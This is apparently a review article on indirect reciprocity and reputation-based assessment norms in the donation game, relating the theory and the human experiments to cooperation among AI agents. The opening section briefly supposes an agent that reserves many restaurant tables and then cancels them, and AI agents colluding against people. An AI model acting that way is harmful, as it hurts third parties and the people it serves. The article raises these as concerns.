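# Indirect reciprocity and reputation-based cooperation among AI agents

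## The donation game and why reputation can make helping strangers pay

Indirect reciprocity is the practice of helping someone because of how that person has treated others. For example, villagers may help a newcomer because they have heard that she helped people where she used to live. Her reward comes from third parties, and the people she helped need never repay her. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and argued that moral systems are fundamentally systems of indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned the idea into a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand, and most later theory builds on it.

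Researchers have recently begun to look for the same disposition in AI agents, mostly large language models that receive a description of a situation in words and reply with an action. Agents that book, buy and negotiate for different users will often encounter one another, but any given pair may never meet again. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, point out that an agent in a large decentralised system therefore cannot count on being able to return a favour to whoever did it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that is told to book a table for dinner and might reserve many, then cancel most of them at the last minute, harming the restaurants and other diners. They also criticised the safety evaluations of the time for looking mainly at one model talking to one human, where such behaviour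 never shows up. Cooperation between agents can also be unwelcome, since they could collude against people, so it matters whom an agent helps and why, as well as how often.

### One decision

The donation game, also called the donor game or helping game, has two players, a donor and a recipient. The donor can either pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing, in which case neither player gains or loses. The recipient makes no choice. With b = 5 and c = 1, the values used throughout, a donor who helps gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5.

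A donor who cares only about its own total compares −1 with 0 and refuses. The trouble with this is easier to see if two players each take both roles towards each other. The row player then earns:

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 4 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, each player gets 1 more by refusing to help. If both refuse for this reason, each ends with 0, when each could have had 4. Larger groups face the same problem. If a hundred players each take one turn as donor and one as recipient, everyone ends with 4 when all of them help, but a lone refuser would get 5.

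Playing many rounds does not solve the problem if partners change and nobody else learns what happened. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a version in which no pair meets twice and only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice. Even if the game never ends, its only subgame-perfect equilibrium (a set of plans from which no player would gain by departing at any point) is for everybody to refuse every time. If all players see the full history, there is also an equilibrium in which everybody helps, provided that a payoff one round from now is worth at least c/b of the same payoff today. With the numbers above, that threshold is only one fifth.

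### Who returns the favour

In direct reciprocity, I help you because you helped me, so the same two players must meet again. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares it with always refusing. If w is the probability that the same two players play another round, two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each on average, while a refuser paired with a tit-for-tat player earns b once and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat does better when w > c/b. With b = 5, c = 1 and w = 1/2, two tit-for-tat players earn 8 each, while the refuser earns 5.

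Indirect reciprocity doesn't require the same two people to meet again, and it comes in two kinds. In the downstream kind, people help those who have helped others. For example, Petra helps Oskar, and Jun, who knows about it, later helps Petra. In the upstream kind, called paying it forward, people who have received help go on to help someone else. Petra helps Oskar, and Oskar then helps Mira. Oskar needs to remember how others have treated him, but he doesn't need to know anything about Mira.

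Nowak and Sigmund trace the upstream idea to Robert Trivers, who founded the theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971. They also discuss a 1989 model in which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson placed individuals in closed loops, where A helps B, B helps C, and so on back to A. Boyd and Richerson found the downstream rule much more effective than the upstream one, though harder to carry out, and concluded that this sort of reciprocity works only in fairly small, closed and long-lasting loops. Experimenters often observe upstream reciprocity, as Masuda (2011) notes in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, yet in most theories it survives only in short cycles such as triangles or with the support of some other mechanism.

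Here, "indirect reciprocity" means the downstream kind, as it normally does when used alone. The labels are not always consistent in the literature, though. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) uses "upstream" and "downstream" the other way round.

### A morning at the fair

Suppose Petra, Oskar and Jun are traders at a large fair, where most people are strangers who will not see each other again. Oskar has to leave his stall for an hour, and Petra agrees to mind it, which costs her 1 in sales and saves him 5. Petra is the donor and Oskar is the recipient. Jun, the observer, watches from across the aisle and judges Petra to be good. That judgment is her reputation with Jun. In most models, a reputation is either good or bad. The rule Jun uses to judge Petra by what she did is his assessment norm.

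In the afternoon Petra needs someone to mind her own stall, and the nearest person is Jun. Jun's action rule is to help people with a good reputation and refuse people with a bad one. He helps Petra, losing 1 while she gains 5, so she finishes the day 4 ahead although Oskar has done nothing for her.

Nowak defines a strategy for indirect reciprocity as an action rule together with an assessment norm. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls the pair a "social norm". Two people can share one part and differ on the other. Suppose Mira refused to help somebody last week, and Petra now refuses to help Mira. Under image scoring, the norm in Nowak and Sigmund's model, helping is good and refusing is bad whoever the recipient is, so Petra's reputation falls. An observer who takes Mira's record into account would leave Petra's reputation unchanged. Even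 if both observers help the good and refuse the bad, they will treat Petra differently.

The first observer needs to know only what Petra did (first-order information), while the second also needs to know something about Mira (second-order information).

### When helping pays

Nowak and Sigmund first simulated 100 players on a computer. Each player started with a score of 0, gained a point for helping and lost one for refusing. A player's strategy was the lowest score a recipient could have and still get its help. In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs, so a player took part in 2.5 interactions on average and had almost no chance of being helped by someone it had helped. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The run started from a random mixture of thresholds, and by generation 166 every player had the threshold 0, which meant helping anyone whose score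 was not negative. For AI agents, Vallinder and Hughes suggest reading payoff not as reproductive success but as the choices of users and developers, who replace agents that do worse than their peers.

The simulation assumed that everybody knew everybody's score. Nowak and Sigmund found an inequality that shows how much of that knowledge can be missing before helping no longer benefits the helper. Nowak's 2006 paper gives a short derivation.

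There are two types of player. A discriminator helps unless it knows the recipient is a defector, and a defector never helps. Let q be the probability that a player knows the other player's reputation, and let each player in a pair act as both donor and recipient.

- When two discriminators meet, each pays c and receives b, so each earns b − c.
- When a defector meets a discriminator, the discriminator sees through it with probability q and refuses. Otherwise the discriminator helps. The defector therefore expects b(1 − q), and the discriminator expects −c(1 − q).
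- Two defectors earn nothing from each other.

Now put a single defector into a large population of discriminators. Almost every meeting anybody has is with a discriminator, so the discriminators earn b − c and the defector earns b(1 − q). Discriminators do better when

b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

A defector saves c by never helping, but loses the benefit b in the fraction q of meetings in which its partner knows its reputation. It therefore does worse than everyone else when bq exceeds c, or equivalently when q exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the defector earns 5 × 0.8 = 4 at q = 0.2, the same as everyone else. It earns more at q = 0.1 (4.5) and less at q = 0.5 (2.5). Nowak and Sigmund note the similarity to Hamilton's rule in biology, where q is replaced by relatedness and natural selection favors helping kin when relatedness exceeds c/b.

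If the condition holds, discriminators can keep defectors out once nearly everybody is a discriminator, but this does not explain how discriminators became so common. A lone discriminator among defectors earns −c(1 − q), which is a loss unless its information is perfect, so a population of defectors is also stable. The two types earn the same payoff when the share of discriminators is c(1 − q) divided by q(b − c).

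There is a second requirement, which the short derivation leaves out. In Nowak and Sigmund's fuller model everybody starts with a good name, and a defector loses it only on first refusing someone. Until then it collects help like anyone else, so lives have to be long enough for its reputation to catch up with it. The average number of rounds per lifetime, with each player equally likely to be donor or recipient in a round, must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 5 and c = 1 the formulas give:

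| q | Defector's payoff among discriminators (who earn 4) | Share of discriminators needed | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | no share is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | no share is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 58% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3% | 1.6 |

Just above the tipping point of q = 0.2, the second requirement is hard to meet because it takes 41 rounds at q = 0.21. A population barely above the tipping point therefore has little protection.

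### What the derivation takes for granted

Discriminators in this model assume strangers are good. If they assumed strangers were bad, a population of discriminators would never make its first gift. Nowak and Sigmund show that this trust would also evolve by itself: where discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, those who think better of strangers outcompete those who think worse of them. They liken the first gift to "an entrance fee to the club" of players with good reputations.

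The model also treats q as one fixed number for all players, but in practice it depends on group size. Nowak and Sigmund ran further simulations in which about ten random onlookers saw each interaction and the benefit was ten times the cost. Averaged over time, strategies that would help a player with a score of 0 made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Sigmund adds that q probably grows over a player's life as it gets to know more people. He also distinguishes a donor who knows nothing about the recipient from one who knows the recipient well but missed its latest act. The 1998 condition concerns the first kind of ignorance.

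The short derivation also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Sigmund gives a stricter version, q > c/[wb(1 − ε)], where w is now the probability of another round with some other partner and ε is the probability that a donor means to help but fails. With w = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the threshold for q rises only from 0.2 to about 0.23. Disagreement between observers is a more serious problem, because the derivation gives each recipient a single reputation, which a donor either knows or does not. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, object that the players who act in one round are the observers in another, so if donors lack information, observers will too, and they will assign reputations on partial evidence. Nowak conceded in 2006 that nobody had exactly analysed the realistic case, in which scores are graded and people hold different opinions of the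 same person.

The derivation also leaves out unconditional helpers, players who help everybody. Among discriminators they earn b − c, the same as the discriminators, so selection doesn't stop them from spreading by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their simulation, the population cycled endlessly from discriminators to unconditional helpers to defectors and back to discriminators. Cooperation lasted much longer when they excluded unconditional helpers.

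A language model may look ahead, unlike the strategies in an evolutionary model. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the players know how many rounds there will be, never helping is the only equilibrium, even with a complete public record. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round because no reward can follow. Since everyone will refuse in the last round regardless, nobody has a reason to help in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that finds the number of rounds in its instructions could work this out, and its refusals would then be weak evidence of its attitude to reputation.

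The last assumption is that discriminators keep their good reputation when they refuse to help defectors. This holds in the short derivation because reputation there simply records a player's type. Under image scoring, observers count only help and refusal, so refusing a defector lowers a discriminator's reputation, and other discriminators may then refuse to help it. Nowak and Sigmund recognized this problem. They thought people's actual behaviour was closer to a rule the economist Robert Sugden had proposed in 1986, under which a player can refuse a bad recipient and keep its good standing. But they worried that observers make mistakes, and that under such a rule one mistaken judgement can spread.

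## Choosing the candidate norms and working out what each predicts

A discriminator can refuse defectors and keep its good reputation only if observers take into account whom it refused. Theorists have proposed several ways for observers to do this. To find out which norm an AI agent follows, a researcher needs a list of those proposals and needs to know where their predictions differ.

If reputations are either good or bad, and observers look only at the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, there are just four situations to judge. The donor may have helped a good recipient, refused a good one, helped a bad one or refused a bad one. An assessment norm is a verdict on each. Writing 1 for "the donor is now good" and 0 for "the donor is now bad", the four norms that come up most often are:

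| Norm | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Simple standing** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Stern judging** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shunning** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each norm has four entries of 0 or 1, so there are sixteen possible norms. The table lists the four under which helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. These four cover every combination of the last two columns, so *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes each norm by those two numbers alone. If every recipient in an experiment has a good reputation, all four norms predict the same behaviour, and no amount of data will distinguish them.

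Suppose Mira has a bad reputation at the fair, and Petra refuses to mind Mira's stall. Observers will consider Petra good under simple standing and stern judging, and bad under image scoring and shunning. If Petra instead minds the stall, they will consider her good under image scoring and simple standing, and bad under stern judging and shunning. Jun helps people he considers good, so how he treats Petra in the two cases shows which norm he uses. If he helps her after the refusal but not after the favour, he uses stern judging.

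*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares the judgements of 21 language models with these four norms. Its methods section prints stern judging as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the row for shunning, but its description of the norm in words agrees with the table above.

### What one failed favour does

Suppose that Petra, Oskar, Jun and Mira all start with good reputations. Each helps people with good reputations and refuses to help people with bad ones, and everyone agrees on who has which. Petra promises to mind Oskar's stall, but her cart breaks down and she never arrives, so observers see only that she did not help.

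| Meeting | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Petra fails to help Oskar | Petra becomes bad | Petra becomes bad |
| Jun meets Petra | He refuses and becomes bad | He refuses and stays good |
| Mira meets Jun | She refuses and becomes bad | She helps and stays good |
| Oskar meets Mira | He refuses and becomes bad | He helps and stays good |
| Petra meets Mira | She refuses and stays bad | She helps and becomes good |

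Under image scoring, one broken cart has given all four traders a bad reputation, and none of them will help another again. Under simple standing, Petra loses one favour because of the accident and regains her good reputation as soon as she helps somebody.

The order of the meetings makes this example worse than average, but the difference also has a general cause. Under image scoring, a donor who helps the good and refuses the bad always ends up with the recipient's reputation. Good traders therefore become bad by refusing bad traders about as often as bad traders become good by helping good ones. As a result, the number of bad traders does not tend to fall, and every new accident adds to it.

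A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let h be the share of players with a good reputation, and suppose that a verdict comes out wrong with a small probability μ. Under image scoring, a donor meets a good recipient with probability h and then becomes good with probability 1 − μ. It meets a bad one with probability 1 − h and then becomes good only by mistake, with probability μ. In the long run,

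h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ, so h = 1/2.

Under image scoring, only half the population has a good reputation for any nonzero probability μ of a wrong verdict, however small. Under simple standing, the donor becomes good with probability 1 − μ whoever it meets, so the share with a good reputation is h = 1 − μ. With one wrong verdict in a hundred, the share is 50% under image scoring and 99% under simple standing. If one intended favour in a hundred also fails, the shares fall to about 34% and 98%.

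Stern judging gives the same figures here as simple standing, and shunning the same as image scoring, because the norms in each pair differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad recipient. That never happens in this calculation, where everyone is a discriminator and discriminators never help bad recipients. The difference can affect the results once other kinds of player are present. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, there is broad consensus that, when reputations are shared, stern judging promotes the most cooperation, with simple standing close behind, while shunning and image scoring generally cannot support cooperation rates above 50%.

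### Whether refusing the bad is worth it

So far everyone has simply followed the rule of helping the good and refusing the bad. A player who cares about its payoff might do something else, and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* has a simple test for this. Let Δv be the total future advantage of having a good reputation rather than a bad one. Helping then pays if

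(verdict on helping − verdict on refusing) × Δv > c.

When everybody helps the good and refuses the bad, and observers ignore the donor's own earlier reputation, Δv, the value of a good reputation over a bad one, equals b. A reputation lasts until its owner's next turn as donor. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average it is a recipient once before then, and it receives b in that turn only if its reputation is good.

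With b = 5 and c = 1, and leaving out errors, helping brings the donor the following gain in reputation, which it should compare with the cost of 1:

| Norm | Gain from helping a good recipient | Gain from helping a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 5 | 5 |
| Simple standing | 5 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 5 | −5 |
| Shunning | 5 | 0 |

Under image scoring, it is in Jun's interest to help Petra despite her bad reputation, because he would give up 1 to protect a good reputation worth 5. Discriminators therefore act against their own interests, although the mechanism depends on them. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised this problem in 2001 and also objected that chance had played a large part in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

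No other strict first-order norm avoids the problem. If observers ignore the recipient, donors gain the same reputation from helping anyone, so if helping good recipients is worthwhile, helping bad ones is too. But once everyone helps regardless of reputation, a good reputation brings no extra help, Δv falls to zero, and the best response is to refuse everybody.

Shunning gives donors a reason to follow the rule, since neither helping nor refusing a bad recipient can earn a good reputation, and refusing leaves the donor with a higher payoff. It fails because donors lose their good reputations merely by meeting someone bad, which leaves half the population bad.

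### The second-order free rider

In research on punishment, second-order free riders are people who contribute to the common good but leave it to others to punish those who don't. In the donation game, these are the unconditional helpers, who leave it to the discriminators to refuse help to defectors.

If discriminators make up a share d of a population and the rest help unconditionally, only the discriminators refuse to help defectors. The condition for keeping defectors out therefore tightens from q > c/b to qd > c/b, where q is still the probability of knowing the other player's reputation. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators must make up more than 20% of the population if everyone knows every reputation, and more than 40% if q is one half.

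Without mistakes, the shares of discriminators and unconditional helpers would shift only by chance. With mistakes, there are always a few people with bad reputations, and only discriminators refuse to help them. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses saves c but loses its good reputation, which is worth bd because only discriminators take reputation into account. Unconditional helpers therefore do better than discriminators as long as bd > c, which here means d > 20%. So the share of discriminators falls towards 20%, which is also the level at which defectors stop losing out, even with perfect information.

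In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) concluded that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur, but that cooperation is evolutionarily stable if people use standing. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using a different strategy would earn less than the majority and so die out.

Under simple standing, refusing to help a bad recipient doesn't harm an agent's reputation. An unconditional helper loses 1 each time it helps a bad recipient and gets nothing in return, so it falls behind agents that refuse, but slowly. If one meeting in fifty is with a bad recipient, it loses only 0.02 per meeting on average. Under stern judging, observers think badly of anyone who helps a bad recipient, so the unconditional helper loses 1 and also a good reputation worth 5.

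It is tempting to infer that stern judging is stable in more circumstances than simple standing. *Exact conditions* shows that it isn't. Both norms are stable when

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − f)],

where μ is the probability of a wrong verdict, e is the probability that an intended favour fails, and f is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost under either norm. The difference lies in how much a player loses by deviating. *Exact conditions* compares discriminators with players who use each of the 15 other possible action rules, at those same error rates, and the average loss from deviating is larger under stern judging. This may be why stern judging usually comes out ahead in evolutionary simulations.

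### The donor's own reputation and the leading eight

A third-order norm also takes into account the donor's previous reputation, which all the norms so far leave out. For example, observers might excuse a respected trader who refuses Mira but think no better of a disreputable one who does the same.

There are now eight situations to judge, because donor and recipient can each be good or bad and the donor can help or refuse. That allows 2⁸ = 256 assessment norms. There are also more action rules, since a donor may act differently depending on its own reputation. An action rule specifies whether to help or refuse for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of an assessment norm with an action rule.

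Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, checked all 4,096. The procedure was to take a large population in which everybody uses the same pair and everybody agrees on reputations, and then ask whether a few players with a different action rule could do as well as the rest. They included two kinds of error: favours that fail, and false reports of what happened. Eight pairs kept cooperation high and resisted every such newcomer, and Ohtsuki and Iwasa called them the "leading eight". The entries they share are:

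| Donor and recipient | What the donor does | Verdict if it helps | Verdict if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | Helps | 1 | 0 |
| Good donor, bad recipient | Refuses | free | 1 |
| Bad donor, good recipient | Helps | 1 | 0 |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | Depends on the free entries | free | free |

Three entries are free, each of which can be good or bad, so there are 2³ = 8 norms. These entries also determine the remaining action. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping would restore the donor's good reputation and refusing would not.

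A later paper, *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006), explains what the fixed entries do. Good players keep helping one another, and anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad. Good players can refuse to help bad ones and remain good, which is the justified refusal that image scoring lacks. A bad player can become good again by helping a good one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa summarized this by saying that players must be nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving.

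The eight norms, with the names now in use, differ as follows:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 1 | 1 | 0 | Helps |
| L2, consistent standing | 0 | 1 | 0 | Helps |
| L3, simple standing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| L5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
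| L6, stern judging | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| L7, staying | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| L8, judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

Simple standing and stern judging are the only two candidate norms under which the donor's own reputation makes no difference. Standing and simple standing are easy to confuse because under both, a good player loses its good reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under standing, a bad player has to help someone to recover its reputation, while under simple standing it can also recover by refusing to help another bad player. An experiment has to vary the donor's earlier reputation to tell these two norms apart.

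Image scoring and shunning miss the list because of a single entry. Under both, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad.

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed the Staying norm in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under Staying, observers don't judge a donor whose recipient is bad, so the donor keeps whatever reputation it had. They noted that, despite intensive research, it was still unclear how observers should assess people who refuse to help the bad.

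### What stability means here

The newcomers in the search can differ from the population only in how they act. Everyone shares one public verdict on each player, and a newcomer cannot change how the population reaches it, so the search leaves open whether a different way of judging could spread. The newcomers are also rare and face a population in which everyone else has the same strategy, a condition that *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* states explicitly. The search therefore does not show what would happen in a population that starts as a mixture of strategies.

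The leading eight also do not explain how cooperation begins. As in Nowak and Sigmund's model, always refusing to help remains stable. This holds under any assessment norm, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps.

Within those limits, when errors are rare, the leading eight are stable whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c. *Exact conditions* lists sixteen more cooperative norms that are stable when b exceeds 2c. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good by doing so. This makes a bad reputation less of a disadvantage, because a bad donor saves c the next time it meets someone good. A good reputation is then worth only b − c instead of b, and it must be worth more than c for donors to help, so b must exceed 2c.

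Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the search to groups that contribute to a common pool. In groups of three, they found 128 norms that kept cooperation high and stable even when contributing brought little profit. Under all of them, players contribute if both partners are good, and a good player holds back if exactly one partner is bad. With a single partner, this rule reduces to the leading eight. For 12 of the 128 norms, a population that starts with too many bad reputations never recovers. The donation game with shared reputations doesn't have this problem, because each norm there leads to a single long-run share of good players, whatever the starting point.

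### Image scoring against standing

Sugden proposed the standing rule in 1986, and the economist Michihiro Kandori later described a norm that Pacheco, Santos and Chalub regard as a forerunner of theirs in *Stern-Judging* (2006). Nowak and Sigmund knew of Sugden's rule when they chose the simpler norm. Researchers then disputed whether the simplification had removed the part that makes the mechanism work.

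The case for standing is largely the one set out above, that image scoring gives people a reason to stop discriminating and lets reputations decay as soon as anybody makes a mistake. Pacheco and colleagues added a different kind of evidence by simulating competition between norms. Their model had 64 tribes of 64 people, and each tribe shared one of the 256 third-order norms. People played the donation game with everyone in their tribe and tended to copy the strategies that earned most. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. The richer tribe won usually or always, depending on the version of the model.

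Pacheco and colleagues ran each simulation for 9,000 generations, then recorded the norms over the next 1,000. They did this 500 times for each value of the benefit. Stern judging consistently did best, whichever form of conflict they used. The tribes could have adopted norms that considered the donor's reputation, but they did not. When Pacheco and colleagues compared individual norms directly, standing and simple standing performed about equally well, and image scoring performed considerably worse.

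Pacheco and colleagues attribute the success of stern judging to its clarity. Every meeting has one good move and one bad move, and a player with a bad reputation can regain a good one in a single step. But their set-up favoured a strict norm, because a single witness judged each act, with an error rate of one in a thousand, and the verdict reached the whole tribe without distortion. The simulation also did not model how members of a tribe come to share a norm.

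The strongest argument for image scoring is that observers need very little information. To judge Petra, Jun needs to know only whether she helped. To apply standing, he also needs to know what people thought of Mira at the time, which may depend on whom Mira had refused before and what people thought of them. If there is a public record of everyone's current reputation, Jun can look Mira up. Otherwise he has to trace the history or rely on hearsay, and one wrong belief about Mira leads him to misjudge Petra as well. Nowak and Sigmund raised this worry in 1998, and later work has borne it out to some extent. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* recounts that the leading eight are vulnerable when observers rely on private and noisy information.

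Image scoring can also be repaired without requiring more information. In a variant called generous scoring, observers always approve of help and sometimes overlook a refusal. *Exact conditions* gives the right probability of overlooking it, which is 1 − c/b if verdicts are never wrong. With b = 5 and c = 1, observers overlook four refusals in five. A donor who refuses then has a one-in-five chance of losing a good reputation worth 5, an average loss of 1, which is exactly what it saves by not helping. Because the donor is equally well off either way, it has no reason to stop discriminating or to continue. When everyone helps the good and refuses the bad, nobody gains by changing, but selection does not remove those who do change, so generous scoring is not evolutionarily stable.

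Pacheco and colleagues argue that stern judging is simple because it needs only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. They cite a finding from online trade that publishing a seller's detailed feedback history produces no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. That finding fits image scoring at least as well, because a seller's rating normally includes no information about the buyer's reputation.

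The theoretical case against image scoring is therefore strongest where verdicts are public and everyone can look up the recipient's reputation. These conditions would hold for AI agents on a platform with a central reputation record, but not for agents that each keep their own notes on one another. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a justified refusal.

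## What experiments with people show about image scoring and standing

Since 2000, economists and biologists have paid people to play the donation game and watched whom they help. The researchers showed fairly easily that people help those who have helped others, but took longer to design experiments that could reveal whether people excuse a justified refusal.

### People help those who have helped

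Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first test, with Swiss students in eight groups of about ten. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes the procedure. The students played six rounds under pseudonyms, and each was a donor once and a recipient once per round. A donor saw every "yes" and "no" the recipient had said so far, then decided whether to give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient would get 4. The experimenters told the students that nobody could repay a gift directly, and paid them anonymously at the end.

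In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Students who rarely gave money gave it only to recipients with very high scores.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) reports a replication at Middlesex University with 60 players in six groups. Recipients who got a donation had scores 0.92 above the average for their group and round, and those who got nothing were 0.46 below it. If scores made no difference to donors, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The analysis left out eleven players who always gave or always refused, because it requires donors who did both. In a second analysis of the same data, the effect appeared only when those players were excluded and scores were adjusted for group and round. The earlier finding that players who rarely gave were choosier did not reappear.

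The replication also lists nine earlier experiments based on the same game. All nine found that people favour recipients who have helped others, but none repeated the original analysis, and members of the original team co-wrote five of the studies.

These results fit standing as well as they fit image scoring. Suppose Petra has helped three people and refused three. Her image score is 0, whoever they were. Under standing, her reputation depends on whether the people she refused were in good standing. In a group where most people are in good standing, most refusals are unjustified, so people with many refusals will usually be in bad standing. Both norms then predict that recipients with higher scores get more help, which is all that Wedekind and Milinski compared. To separate the norms, researchers need to see how others treat people who have refused someone in bad standing.

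### A player who always refuses

In 2001, Milinski and three colleagues ran an experiment with 23 groups, each with six ordinary participants and a seventh whom they had secretly instructed to refuse to help every time. After a few rounds, everybody had reason to refuse the seventh player. Image scorers would penalize anyone who did so, while players using standing would not.

Over 16 rounds, other players refused to help people who had turned down the planted player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These people also refused others less often, as if making up for it, which would be pointless if they expected the group to excuse them. This is evidence of how they expected others to judge them, but people can expect a harsh judgement without agreeing with it.

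Milinski and colleagues also varied what the screen showed. Donors saw first-order and second-order information in 12 groups and only first-order information in the other 11. The extra information made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks this is probably because everyone had watched all the earlier decisions, so the groups with "little information" could have worked out who had refused whom. The experiment therefore shows that people did not use the context of a refusal when they had to keep track of seven players over 16 rounds. They might still use it if the screen kept a record for them.

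### Showing whom the recipient refused

*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) reports an experiment in which 192 Penn State students played 14 rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Helping cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75 and gave the recipient $1.25. Depending on the treatment, the donor saw nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last act as a donor, or that act together with the last act of the person it affected (second-order information).

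Without information about the recipient, 75% of donors helped at the low cost and 19% at the high cost. The 1998 model predicts no help in these conditions, because nobody knows anyone's reputation. A cooperation rate of 75% is therefore evidence of indirect reciprocity only if it exceeds the rate at which the same people help when they know nothing about the recipient.

The better measure is the reputation gradient, the cooperation rate towards recipients with a good record minus the rate towards those with a bad one. Bolton and colleagues report it pooled over the two costs, as a rise from 39% to 60% when donors saw only the recipient's last act. Pooling exaggerates it. In the low-cost sessions there were both more people with a good record and more help for everybody, so some of the gap comes from the price. Within each price the gradients are:

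| What the donor saw | Cost | Recipient last refused | Recipient last helped | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last act only | $0.25 | 58% | 69% | 11 points |
| Last act only | $0.75 | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| Last act and its context | $0.25 | 57% | 90% | 33 points |
| Last act and its context | $0.75 | 31% | 60% | 29 points |

Adding the context more than doubled the gradient at either price. Nearly all the increase came from extra help for people who had helped, while people who had refused received no more help than before.

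The four kinds of recipient in the second-order condition match the four situations that define an assessment norm. The cooperation rates towards them were:

| What the recipient had last done | Cost $0.25 | Cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |

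(The article's running text has the 80% and the 66% the other way round, but only the placing in its table fits the averages printed there.)

At the low cost, the results look like simple standing, since only people who refused a helper did badly. At the high cost, donors gave almost no credit for refusing a refuser, and less credit for helping a refuser than for helping a helper, a pattern somewhere between image scoring and shunning. Both interpretations are uncertain. The difference between justified and unjustified refusals could easily be due to chance at both costs (p = 0.15 and 0.41), and the low-cost figure rests on few cases because few people refused. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of helper is slightly stronger (p = 0.08 and 0.06).

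Bolton and colleagues conclude that people penalize both cheaters and those who fail to punish cheaters. Their evidence is stronger for the second claim than for the idea that people excuse justified refusals.

### Protecting one's own name

A donor who helps someone with a good record may be rewarding that person, and may also be trying to improve his own record, which others will see. Seinen and Schram found signs of both motives in *Social Status and Group Norms* (2006). They paired people at random in a repeated helping game and showed donors the recipient's recent decisions. Many donors responded to this record, and a substantial number also responded to their own. Everyone's record was visible in the main treatments, so Seinen and Schram could not say how much each motive contributed. Bolton and colleagues point out that the same people met repeatedly, which means some of the helping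 could have been direct reciprocity. Seinen and Schram tried to discourage this by letting participants believe the group was twice its real size. The interpretation therefore depends on whether participants believed it.

In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), Engelmann and Fischbacher hid some players' scores so that those players could not gain reputation by helping. They ran five sessions in Zurich, each with 16 students and 80 periods. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. At any time, half the players had a visible score, showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor, and the other half had a hidden one. The groups swapped after period 40. (Engelmann and Fischbacher call these scores public and private, but "private" here means that donors could not see the score, not that observers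 disagreed about it.) Donors with hidden scores could still see the record of a recipient whose score was visible.

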